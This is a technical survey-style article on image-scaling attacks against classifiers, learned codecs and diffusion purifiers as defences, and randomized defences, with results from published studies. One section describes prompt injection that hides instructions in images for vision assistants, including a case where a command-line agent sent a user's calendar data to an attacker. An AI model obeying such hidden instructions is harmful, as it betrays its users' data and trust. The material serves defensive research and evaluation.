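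An attacker can even replace the small image with an unrelated picture. If the two pictures differ by a root-mean-square of 80 levels, the tampered photograph differs from the original by only 20 levels at a fourfold reduction and 8 at a tenfold one. Individual pixels may change a lot, so the attack usually exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255. It does not depend on a weakness in the classifier, which may label the substituted picture correctly.

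### Which software was affected

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the attack using a 4×4 image reduced to 2×2, where three-quarters of the pixels do not affect the result. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated it by searching for the smallest change to one picture that makes it shrink to another. They tested three machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and found that the default scaler in each was vulnerable. The attack worked on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. They did not verify it on Lanczos scaling, which uses a wider kernel, or on area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block.

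Keeping the scaler and input size secret gave little protection. Xiao and colleagues worked out both for commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent by searching 600 combinations with about 150 test images. They then hid a picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things, and the services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every photograph "sheep" or "goat".

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three imaging libraries to find out why some scalers were easier to attack than others. The table gives the kernel widths they found in the versions current at the time.

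| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β | β |

A kernel of fixed width leaves gaps between its windows once the image is large enough, and an attacker can submit a large image. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels instead grow with the reduction, so their windows always overlap. In a study with 36 people, most participants failed to notice attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow when the image was shrunk more than fivefold. They always noticed the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, because the attacker had to alter so much of the photograph.

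### Averaging over all the pixels

Area scaling gives each pixel in a 4×4 block a weight of 1/16. Turning one pixel from black to white raises the average by only 16 of the 255 levels, so an attacker who wants a larger change must alter many pixels. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks for area scaling. Both always produced the target image when the photograph was scaled down, but they overwrote so much of the photograph that the target was visible at full size. Letting the attacker pick the most suitable photograph for each target didn't solve this.

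Many libraries offer similar protection as an option called anti-aliasing, which widens the kernel to avoid false patterns in shrunken images. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) tested this option in TensorFlow, where it was off by default. He hid ImageNet photographs inside 1,000 others and ran the Inception v3 classifier on the resulting images.

| | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
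|---|---|---|
| Default scaling | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| With anti-aliasing | 85.0% | 82.1% |

The attack in this test was built for the default scaler, so the last figure doesn't apply to an attacker who expects anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing slightly blurs the image, which probably explains the two-point loss on clean images. It can also be orders of magnitude slower on large images.

Averaging removes the advantage that the scaler gave the attacker, but it doesn't protect the classifier from ordinary adversarial perturbations.

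### Attacking the scaler and the classifier together

Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image before scaling it when a system must keep a vulnerable scaler. Their median filter replaces each pixel that the scaler will read with the median of its neighbours, excluding neighbours that the scaler also reads. The filter stopped every existing attack they tried and restored the original prediction in at least 99.6% of cases. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change around 40% of the pixels in each window to defeat it, which left obvious traces.

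Those tests all involved swapping in a different picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could instead use the scaler to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which changes each value only slightly. A median resists small changes much less than large ones. For example, a window with the values 90, 94, 97, 99, 100, 102, 105, 109 and 115 has a median of 100. Raising the median to 200 requires raising five values by 85 to 100 levels each. Raising it to 102 requires raising a single pixel by 2 levels, whereas raising the average by 2 requires a total change of 18.

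Gao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs shrunk from 672 to 224 pixels by OpenCV's bilinear method. At exactly a threefold reduction, each sampling point falls on the centre of a pixel, so this method reads only one pixel in nine. The attacker used HopSkipJump and saw only the final labels. The table gives the median L2 length of the perturbations, divided by the reduction factor to allow for image size. The figures in brackets are the share of attacks that needed a length of at most 1.0.

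| What the attack targets | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, on small images | 1.78 (33.0%) | 0.94 (53.0%) |
| Scaler and classifier | 0.45 (74.0%) | 0.28 (90.0%) |
| Median filter, scaler and classifier, standard gradient estimate | 6.01 (19.0%) | 2.31 (34.0%) |
| Median filter, scaler and classifier, estimate adapted to the filter | 1.24 (39.2%) | 0.68 (67.0%) |

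Much of the strong protection that the median filter appears to give in the third row came from a poor search, as the fourth row shows. With the adapted estimate, the filtered system was easier to attack than the classifier alone, so the filter had not removed the scaler's weakness.

The calculation for narrow kernels predicts that the relative size of the perturbation falls in proportion to the reduction factor, and a second experiment, on photographs of faces, agrees closely. After 10,000 queries, the median size was 5.26 without scaling, 1.73 with a threefold reduction and 1.03 with a fivefold one. A two-step attack, which finds a small adversarial image first and then hides it in a large one, did worse with 20,000 queries than the joint attack did with 5,000. Hiding the image alters it slightly, which may undo a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary.

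Four of the five add-on defences that Gao and colleagues tested failed in this way. The exception picks a random neighbour for each pixel, which on average gives every pixel in the window equal weight, much like area scaling. The joint attack also gained nothing from OpenCV's area scaling or Pillow's bilinear scaling, even with full access to the gradients. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a vulnerable scaler rather than adding a defence to it, though they acknowledge that the model may need retraining with a new scaler.

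### Detecting a tampered image

The other three defences that failed were detectors from *Decamouflage* (2020). One shrinks an image, which would reveal a hidden picture, then enlarges it and compares the result with the original. Another applies a minimum filter to expose altered pixels, and the third checks the image's frequency spectrum for unusual peaks. All three rely on traces of a substituted picture, which the perturbations in the joint attack were too small to leave.

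*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) improved on the peak search. A scaler reads pixels at regular intervals, so tampering with them produces peaks at frequencies that a defender can calculate in advance. Natural images can also have peaks, but usually at other frequencies. Checking only the calculated frequencies caught every attack that replaced the whole downscaled image and 90% of those that changed only a small area of it. Methods that compare pixels caught at least three-quarters of the attacks that changed a small area.

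The ranking reversed once the attacker knew about the detector. Frequency analysis failed, but the pixel comparisons still worked, so the 2023 study recommends using both. A safe scaler neutralises an attack without revealing it, so detection is still useful, for example to find tampered pictures in a training set.

### Assistants that shrink what users upload

Recent attacks target assistants that read images and can act on a user's behalf. In these attacks, known as prompt injection, the attacker hides written instructions in an image. The aim is now to make the model follow those instructions rather than mislabel the image.

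Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes working attacks on the Genspark assistant and several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. The attack text became readable only after the service shrank the image. In one demonstration, Gemini's command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. This also required a second weakness, a default setting that let the tool take such actions without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice by showing users the full-size image while the model received the small one.

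Trail of Bits advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems safest, especially since the attacks aren't limited to the three it discusses (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic). It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusts its perturbations according to the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods. The evidence is thin, since the tests used only 20 images and the abstract gives a different figure, 84.5%. The average root-mean-square change was about 18 to 22 levels, more than an L∞ budget of 8/255 would allow, although the paper calls the perturbations imperceptible.

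A larger test suggests that the risk depends heavily on how far the service shrinks the image. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 textured scenes, such as foliage and woven cloth, with instructions worked into the pattern. An attack counted as successful if a model failed to report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after the image was shrunk. The figures are averages over four commercial models.

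| Size after shrinking | Success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

In these images, unlike the earlier ones, the letters are part of the scene's coarse structure, and shrinking removes the fine texture that disguised them. Anti-aliasing would probably not help, because averaging preserves coarse shapes. The scenes are also new images rather than slightly altered photographs, so the usual perturbation budget doesn't apply.

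A model can read a hidden instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages used by AI agents, the agents' behaviour changed in only about 4% of cases. A detector that checks whether an image means the same thing at several sizes cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 61.4% to 24.3%, without rejecting any of the matched clean images. Against attackers who had adapted to the detector, it cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but they had only one round to adapt.

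## Do learned compression and generative purification leave a smaller set?

JPEG follows the same rules for every picture, but a neural network can learn from a large collection of photographs which details to keep and how to rebuild the rest. Two defences put such a network in front of the classifier. A learned codec compresses and reconstructs the image, while a diffusion purifier adds noise to the image and then removes the noise.

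In the strongest published tests with ordinary classifiers, learned compression and generative purification both leave fewer images open to attack than JPEG does. The benefit is much smaller than early reports suggested, and adding either defence to classifiers already trained for robustness has made them easier to attack.

### How a learned codec rebuilds an image

1. An encoder network turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers.
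2. The codec rounds these numbers and stores them.
3. A decoder network turns the rounded numbers back into an image.

As with JPEG, all the images in a rounding cell produce the same reconstruction. But a learned encoder is nonlinear, so its cells can have irregular shapes instead of being boxes.

Developers judge the result by its distortion and its realism. Distortion is the average distance between an original and its reconstruction. Realism is how closely the reconstructions, taken together, resemble natural photographs, and measuring it doesn't require the originals. If a codec has lost the exact position of every blade of grass in a lawn, it can fill the area with a smooth green patch, which keeps distortion low but looks artificial. It can also invent blades of grass, which look real but increase distortion because most are in the wrong place.

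Räber and colleagues define realism as −d(p_reconstructed, p_natural), where d measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Codec training typically minimises

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism,

where the rate is the number of bits needed to store the image. A larger β makes the decoder invent more plausible detail.

### Comparing low and high realism

*Keep It Real* (Räber et al., 2025) argues that realism makes a codec harder to attack. Its evidence comes from pairs of codecs that differ in realism. HiFiC is a high-realism counterpart of Hyperprior, which aims for low distortion, while MRIC and CRDR each have an adjustable realism setting. The paper also compares ELIC and JPEG, which have no high-realism version in the study.

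The classifiers were a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ordinary ImageNet images. Besides an unaware attack, the researchers tried five that used the codec:

- PGD with the codec's own gradients.
- BPDA with the identity as the stand-in.
- BPDA with a trained network as the stand-in.
- PGD with gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting.
- An attack that ignores the classifier and tries to make the reconstruction as distorted as possible.

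The table gives ResNet50's accuracy under the most successful attack on each codec, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The last column is that accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack.

| Codec | Realism | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | low | 78.73% | 0.98% | 1% |
| HiFiC | high | 61.53% | 11.83% | 19% |
| CRDR | low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 35% |
| CRDR | high | 61.72% | 34.50% | 56% |
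| MRIC | low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 51% |
| MRIC | high | 63.06% | 39.00% | 62% |
| ELIC | low | 60.03% | 16.43% | 27% |
| JPEG | low | 70.30% | 5.19% | 7% |

The high-realism version did better in all three pairs, and also at 8/255 and 16/255. The same was true of the two pairs tested on the vision transformer. The attack on distortion alone was weak, leaving high-realism CRDR with 55.67% accuracy.

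Comparisons between different codecs fit the theory less well. ELIC kept more accuracy than HiFiC on both classifiers, and low-realism MRIC kept more than twice as much as HiFiC. Realism can't be the only factor, so the best evidence comes from comparing different settings of the same codec, as with MRIC and CRDR.

### What a longer search found

Most of these attacks ran for only ten rounds. Räber and colleagues also attacked CRDR for longer on 5,000 images, using its own gradients.

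| Rounds of PGD | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Running the attack for 400 rounds instead of ten removed nearly half of high-realism CRDR's apparent robustness at 4/255. JPEG's accuracy after 400 rounds was 0.26%. The feasible set is therefore nonempty for at least 81% of images with high-realism CRDR and more than 99% with JPEG. The study did not include the longer attack on MRIC, so its 39% accuracy is probably too high as well.

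Part of the gap in accuracy under attack between CRDR's two settings was already present without an attack. On these 5,000 images, clean accuracy was 62.02% at high realism and 46.14% at low realism. After 400 rounds, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%. Accuracy under attack was therefore 2.5 times as high with high realism, but the share kept was only 1.9 times as high. The second ratio may understate the difference, because the low-realism version classifies fewer images correctly and these may be the easier ones, which would inflate its share. It would be fairer to compare the versions only on images that both classify correctly before the attack.

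At 4/255, the last doubling of the search lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Realism's advantage therefore remains after a fairly thorough search of one kind, but a different search might find more errors.

### Is the advantage real or due to gradient masking?

Hyperprior, the earlier example of severe masking, kept 78.84% accuracy under a direct attack with its own gradients, but 48.76% under the unaware attack and 0.98% under an attack with a trained stand-in. Against high-realism CRDR, the direct attack was the strongest. It reduced accuracy to 35.88%, compared with 47.62% for the trained stand-in and 59.80% for the unaware attack, so the codec's own gradients helped the attacker.

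However, they weren't the best available gradients. At 8/255, attacking high-realism CRDR with gradients from its own setting (β = 5.12) left 24.32% accuracy, while gradients from a less realistic setting (β = 0.64) left 21.18%. This suggests mild gradient masking.

Räber and colleagues also plotted how the loss varied around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. They reasonably conclude that realism doesn't add to gradient masking. But the loss was about six times as variable with the codec at either setting as without it, so the measurements don't rule out masking at both. They acknowledge in their appendix that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

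They also argue that CRDR's robustness at small budgets is probably genuine, since CRDR fails at large ones. This is weaker evidence, because even a poor search can find the plentiful errors at large budgets and still miss the rare ones at small budgets.

At 16/255, attacking through the codec's own gradients for 100 rounds left 2.54% accuracy. Ten rounds left 13.93%, more than the 7.98% left by 100 rounds with the trained stand-in. Räber and colleagues suggest that the true gradients become less useful for such heavily altered images, but the difference in rounds is a simpler explanation.

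### Why might realism help?

Räber and colleagues offer two explanations: realistic reconstructions resemble the photographs the classifier was trained on, and the invented detail hides the perturbation. The first fits the results better. These codecs are deterministic, so an attacker can compute the invented detail in advance.

MRIC helps separate the possibilities because its realism setting affects only the decoder. At either setting, the space of images is divided into the same cells, and an attacker with a given budget can reach the same ones. The setting changes only the image decoded from each cell, and with it the classifier's output. Realism therefore can't remove more of the perturbation here, but it can produce an image that the classifier handles more reliably.

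If so, retraining the classifier on low-realism reconstructions should narrow the gap. The study used only pretrained classifiers, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain.

### Adding a codec to a robust classifier

A codec that shrank the feasible set in general should also help a classifier trained on adversarial examples. But when Räber and colleagues placed high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, every model lost accuracy. The loss was 3.9 to 6.0 points under attack at 4/255 and 1.4 to 2.7 points without an attack, so the extra errors on clean images don't fully explain the loss under attack.

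The best model fell from 70.66% to 66.76% under attack. Even the weakest model scored 58.00% without the codec, well above the 39.00% of an ordinary ResNet50 behind high-realism MRIC. Räber and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that compression discards features that robust models rely on, or that these models are too closely fitted to unprocessed ImageNet pictures and PGD noise.

### A result that repeated compression seemed to give

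Earlier in 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues argued more broadly for learned codecs in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They used Imagenette, which consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and attacked with ten steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy at 8/255.

| Codec | ResNet50, unaware | ResNet50, aware | Transformer, unaware | Transformer, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
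| None | 3.7% | – | 0.8% | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98.6% | 21.8% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| ELIC | 98.0% | 32.1% | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| HiFiC | 96.3% | 21.6% | 98.4% | 10.0% |

The learned codecs had a clear advantage on the transformer. On ResNet50, HiFiC did no better than JPEG against an aware attack. ELIC beat HiFiC on both classifiers, which again is hard to explain by realism alone.

The paper also reported that compressing an image several times strengthened the defence. After five rounds of JPEG, accuracy on Imagenette exceeded 90% at 8/255, even though the attacker used gradients through all five.

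*Keep It Real* overturned this result. For the same defence of 50 rounds of JPEG on ImageNet, accuracy was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker computed them through only one. With a single round of JPEG as the defence, accuracy was 5.50%, so the other 49 rounds added almost nothing except gradient masking.

The likely reason is that the cubic substitute for rounding gives almost no gradient on an image that has already been JPEG-compressed, so each further round of compression removes most of the remaining gradient. An attacker can skip those rounds because compressing a JPEG image again barely changes it.

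### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a defence called DiffPure:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise: x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise, and remove a little of it.
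3. Repeat until the sampler reaches the noise-free end of the process.
4. Pass the result to the classifier.

The value of α sets the amount of noise, which has to be enough to remove the perturbation without erasing what the picture shows. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues went a tenth of the way through the model's noise schedule. After correcting for the shrinking, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 43 levels, more than five times a budget of 8 levels.

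Adding noise provably brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. This result applies to the distributions as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular image correctly.

The first step draws random noise. The DDPM sampler also adds fresh noise during denoising, while the DDIM sampler denoises deterministically, so its only randomness comes from the first step. If the defender fixes every random draw, the purifier becomes a fixed transformation T with an ordinary feasible set. Otherwise, each run has its own T, and a perturbation that works in one run may fail in the next.

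### How the reported robustness fell

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.93% with a ResNet-50.

The gradient was the weak point. Purification runs the network dozens of times, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep the results of every run in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking purifiers: memory use, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode.

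Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, backpropagated through a purification process with fewer denoising steps. Using the same kind of PGD attack, they measured 74.38% accuracy with gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process. On a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy from the published 71.29% to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.83%.

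*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) presents an attack that computes exact gradients through the full purification process. The attack saves each intermediate image and its noise, then recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant.

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Reported by Nie and colleagues | Measured by Du and colleagues |
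|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 41.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |

The ImageNet tests used only 100 images, so the sampling error is four or five percentage points. The ResNet-50 system classified 77% of the clean images correctly, so it kept 29% of its accuracy under attack. High-realism CRDR kept 31% at the same budget after 400 rounds. The tests used different images and searches, so the small difference means little, but the results don't suggest that diffusion protects an ordinary classifier better than a good learned codec. Räber and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier designed by Lee and Kim took over an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds.

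Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier based on an energy-based model, another kind of image generator. BPDA had reduced the original version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.90%. On a version retrained with smoother activation functions, BPDA reduced accuracy to 49.80%, while exact gradients reduced it to 6.08%.

The way researchers score a random defence can also change its measured accuracy. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% when they purified each attacked image once, but from 55% to 58% when they combined 50 purifications. They also re-scored images produced by *DiffAttack*, which had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure, and obtained 61.57%. They argue that an attack appears too strong if an image counts as broken at the first wrong answer, since an unlucky noise draw may have caused that answer.

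### Improved purifiers and robust classifiers

Lee and Kim's own purifier cleans the image eight times, using less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten runs of this process. Under their attack, it scored 55.82% on CIFAR-10 and 42.15% on ImageNet at the same budgets as before.

Räber and colleagues attacked a weaker version with only nine denoising steps, on 64 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly. At 8/255, accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of a 100-round attack, or about 20% after allowing for images misclassified without an attack. This doesn't contradict the 42.15%, because the budget was larger and the defence weaker, but nobody had yet designed an attack specifically for the full purifier. Even this small test took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

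Their trained stand-in was very effective against Hyperprior but didn't lower accuracy here. Accuracy under attack was 69% at 8/255, slightly above the 68% measured without an attack. They suspect that a deterministic network can't approximate a purifier whose output varies so much from run to run.

As with CRDR, purification harmed classifiers that were already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported, based on attacks with the adjoint method, that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained network. Lee and Kim used better gradients and found the opposite. One adversarially trained network scored 69.03% on CIFAR-10 without purification, 58.24% with the usual amount of noise and 52.97% with twice as many noising steps.

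### What remains when the noise is fixed

Nie and colleagues' results suggested that randomness was important. When they made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then tested attackers who knew the random draws. The DDIM purifier lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. The DDPM purifier kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising.

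Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the purifier's random noise during both the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%, under a BPDA attack that may have missed further errors. With fixed noise, the feasible set is therefore nonempty for at least 76% of the CIFAR-10 images and 70% of the ImageNet images. An attacker who can't predict the noise has a harder task, but the purifier itself removes much less of the threat than the 71.9% and 63.7% figures imply.

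Liu and Wei also found that purification doesn't work by restoring the original picture, at least as measured by L2 distance. The average distance between an attacked CIFAR-10 image and its clean original rose from 1.08 before DDPM purification to 3.64 afterwards.

Closeness to natural images didn't explain the results either. Liu and Wei measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which codec research also usually uses as a proxy for realism. Purification brought attacked images, as a group, closer to clean ones, but a smaller distance didn't consistently mean higher accuracy under attack across purifiers and noise levels.

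The compression rate predicted accuracy much better. With the noise fixed, purification makes two slightly different inputs more alike. Liu and Wei define the compression rate as the size of a small random change after purification divided by its size before. The table gives this rate and the accuracy under attack for two samplers on CIFAR-10.

| Noising steps | DDPM rate | DDPM accuracy | DDIM rate | DDIM accuracy |
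|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

Accuracy rises as the compression rate falls, and both samplers lie close to the same curve. This agrees with the earlier analysis of filters, where a defence helps if it shrinks the perturbation more than the margin. It also suggests testing the realism theory by measuring CRDR's compression rate at each realism setting, which would show whether the more realistic reconstructions also respond less to small changes in the input.

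But the rate is an average over random changes, and an attacker chooses the direction of the change. According to Liu and Wei, purification mainly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserves those that lead to another natural-looking image.

Attacks can exploit the preserved changes. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers against DiffBreak, which makes low-frequency changes meant to keep the image perceptually similar to the original. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0% for a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoising purifier, although *TARO*'s own defence retained more accuracy. DiffBreak doesn't limit its changes by a norm, so this result doesn't give the size of the feasible set at 8/255.

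Purifiers have also been applied to software agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked several of these purifiers with gradients through every denoising step, then checked whether the attack had converged. Running the attack for longer on 20 shopping pages lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another. In a separate check on ten pages, accuracy was still 30% and 35% at a budget of 128/255. If the attack could alter the whole page, that budget was large enough to turn every page the same grey, so unless an agent can score about 30% by guessing, the attack was still failing to find perturbations that cause errors.

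## What changes when noise or random choice is added?

A diffusion purifier, or any other system that adds random noise or picks a random crop, can give different answers on two runs with the same image. A perturbation then succeeds with some probability, and the feasible set depends on how high that probability has to be.

### Success becomes a probability

Let p(δ) be the probability, over the random choices in T, that f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y. For a chosen level τ, the feasible set contains every δ within the budget and the pixel range for which p(δ) > τ. Raising τ can only remove members. If T is fixed, p(δ) is always 0 or 1, so any τ with 0 ≤ τ < 1 gives the earlier definition.

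For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the effect of τ has a simple formula. Let d be the distance to the flat decision boundary, and let the noise have standard deviation σ in every input value. A perturbation of length s aimed straight at the boundary succeeds with probability Φ((s − d)/σ), so the smallest member of the feasible set has an L2 length of

d + σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The table uses d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1.

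| Required probability of success | Smallest L2 perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.63 |
| 99% | 0.73 |

The noise makes no difference to an attacker who needs a 50% chance of success. It protects the system against an attacker who needs to be almost certain of success, but helps one who can accept a low chance.

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly is in the second position. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a system answers correctly with probability q, it withstands N independent tries with probability q^N. If q is 95%, it withstands ten tries 60% of the time and a hundred tries 0.6% of the time. In the linear example, an attacker with a hundred tries has an even chance of success with a perturbation of only 0.25. Reusing the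 same noise for every query removes the advantage of repeated tries.

Many random defences run T several times and combine the answers, so with two classes the relevant level is near one half. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines the defended classifier as the average output over all random draws. This average is a fixed function of the image, but a small sample estimates it poorly. Evaluations typically use 10 to 30 draws, while the study's purifier needed about 150 for stable predictions.

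Du and colleagues use the same definition. When they averaged 50 purifications instead of using one, DiffPure's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging moves the prediction for each image towards the label it receives most often, which is wrong for a successfully attacked image.

### Averaging gradients over random draws

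An attacker usually knows which random choices T can make and how likely each one is, but can't predict the next draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. In each round of PGD, the attacker draws m random versions of T, computes the gradient through each, and steps in the direction of the average:

∇E[L(f(T(x′)), y)] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f(Tⱼ(x′)), y).

The attacker lowers the earlier score, 2z₁ − z₂, by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. If T swaps the two pixels half the time, then on each swap the attacker has to brighten the first and darken the second instead. When PGD uses one draw per round and moves by the sign of the gradient, these opposite steps tend to cancel. EOT uses the average of the two weight vectors, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which is (0.5, 0.5), so it darkens both pixels. This lowers the score whether or not T swaps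 them.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

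Athalye and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to defences, including one that resized each image to a random size and padded it at random. The defence's designers had attacked it with perturbations fitted to a few fixed resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a search over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with an L∞ budget of 0.031. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. A perturbation with p(δ) = 0.9 would pass this test only 35% of the time.

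A random defence can look stronger than it is when the attack uses too few random draws per step. *DRIFT* tested a defence that uses random filters and found that increasing the draws from 5 to 20 per attack step lowered the defence's robust accuracy by about 19 percentage points at perturbation budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

### Filaments and balls

Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filters stop differently shaped attacks and should therefore work well together. They fix the total volume of errors within an L2 distance r of the image, then ask which arrangement of that volume best defeats each defence.

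A filter weakens a perturbation, so the errors should lie as close to the image as possible to stay within reach. Stalder and colleagues assume that the errors connect to the rest of the wrong class and that the decision boundary can't bend too sharply. Under these assumptions, the best shape for the error region is a thin filament that runs from the edge of the perturbation budget towards the image. Noise would easily push an attacked image out of such a filament.

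When the defence adds noise, the best error set for the attacker is a ball centred on the attacked image, because the noisy image is then most likely to stay misclassified. Stalder and colleagues place this ball at the edge of the perturbation budget, where a filter could keep the attacker from reaching it. An error set of limited volume can't form both a long filament and a large ball, so combining noise with a filter should leave the attacker with fewer options.

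### Which steps of the derivation hold?

Let the filament have cross-section S and the errors have total volume V. The filament's length is V/S, and its tip is at a distance of r − V/S from the image. If the filter shrinks perturbations along the filament by a factor λ, the attacker needs a perturbation 1/λ times as long. It fits the budget when

(r − V/S)/λ ≤ r, or V ≥ (1 − λ)rS.

Stalder and colleagues reverse the inequality in an intermediate step, but their final formula has the correct sign. They also take λ to be the smallest eigenvalue of the filter's Jacobian, which corresponds to the direction the filter weakens most. The worst case for the defender is a filament along the direction the filter weakens least, which corresponds to the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues range from 0.5 to 0.9, the published condition requires a filament half as long as the budget radius, but one-tenth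 is enough. A blur that passes uniform brightening at full strength has a largest eigenvalue of 1, so it offers no protection against a filament in that direction.

The next step uses the volume bound discussed earlier. This bound shrinks with the filter's determinant, even though a contracting filter enlarges the preimage. The bound also contains the factor (r − l)/r, where l is the filament's length. This factor approaches zero as the filament approaches the image, when the attack is easiest.

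Stalder and colleagues then ask whether the noise or the filter should come first. For a filter followed by noise, they multiply the error volume by the inverse of the determinant. They describe this inverse as less than 1, but for a contraction it is greater than 1.

The factor is also assigned to the wrong order of filtering and noise. If the noise comes first, the filter weakens it along with the attack, so the attacked image is more likely to stay misclassified. The two mistakes cancel out, and Stalder and colleagues are right that the geometry favours filtering first. They don't rely on this, because they expect adding noise first to give better accuracy on clean images.

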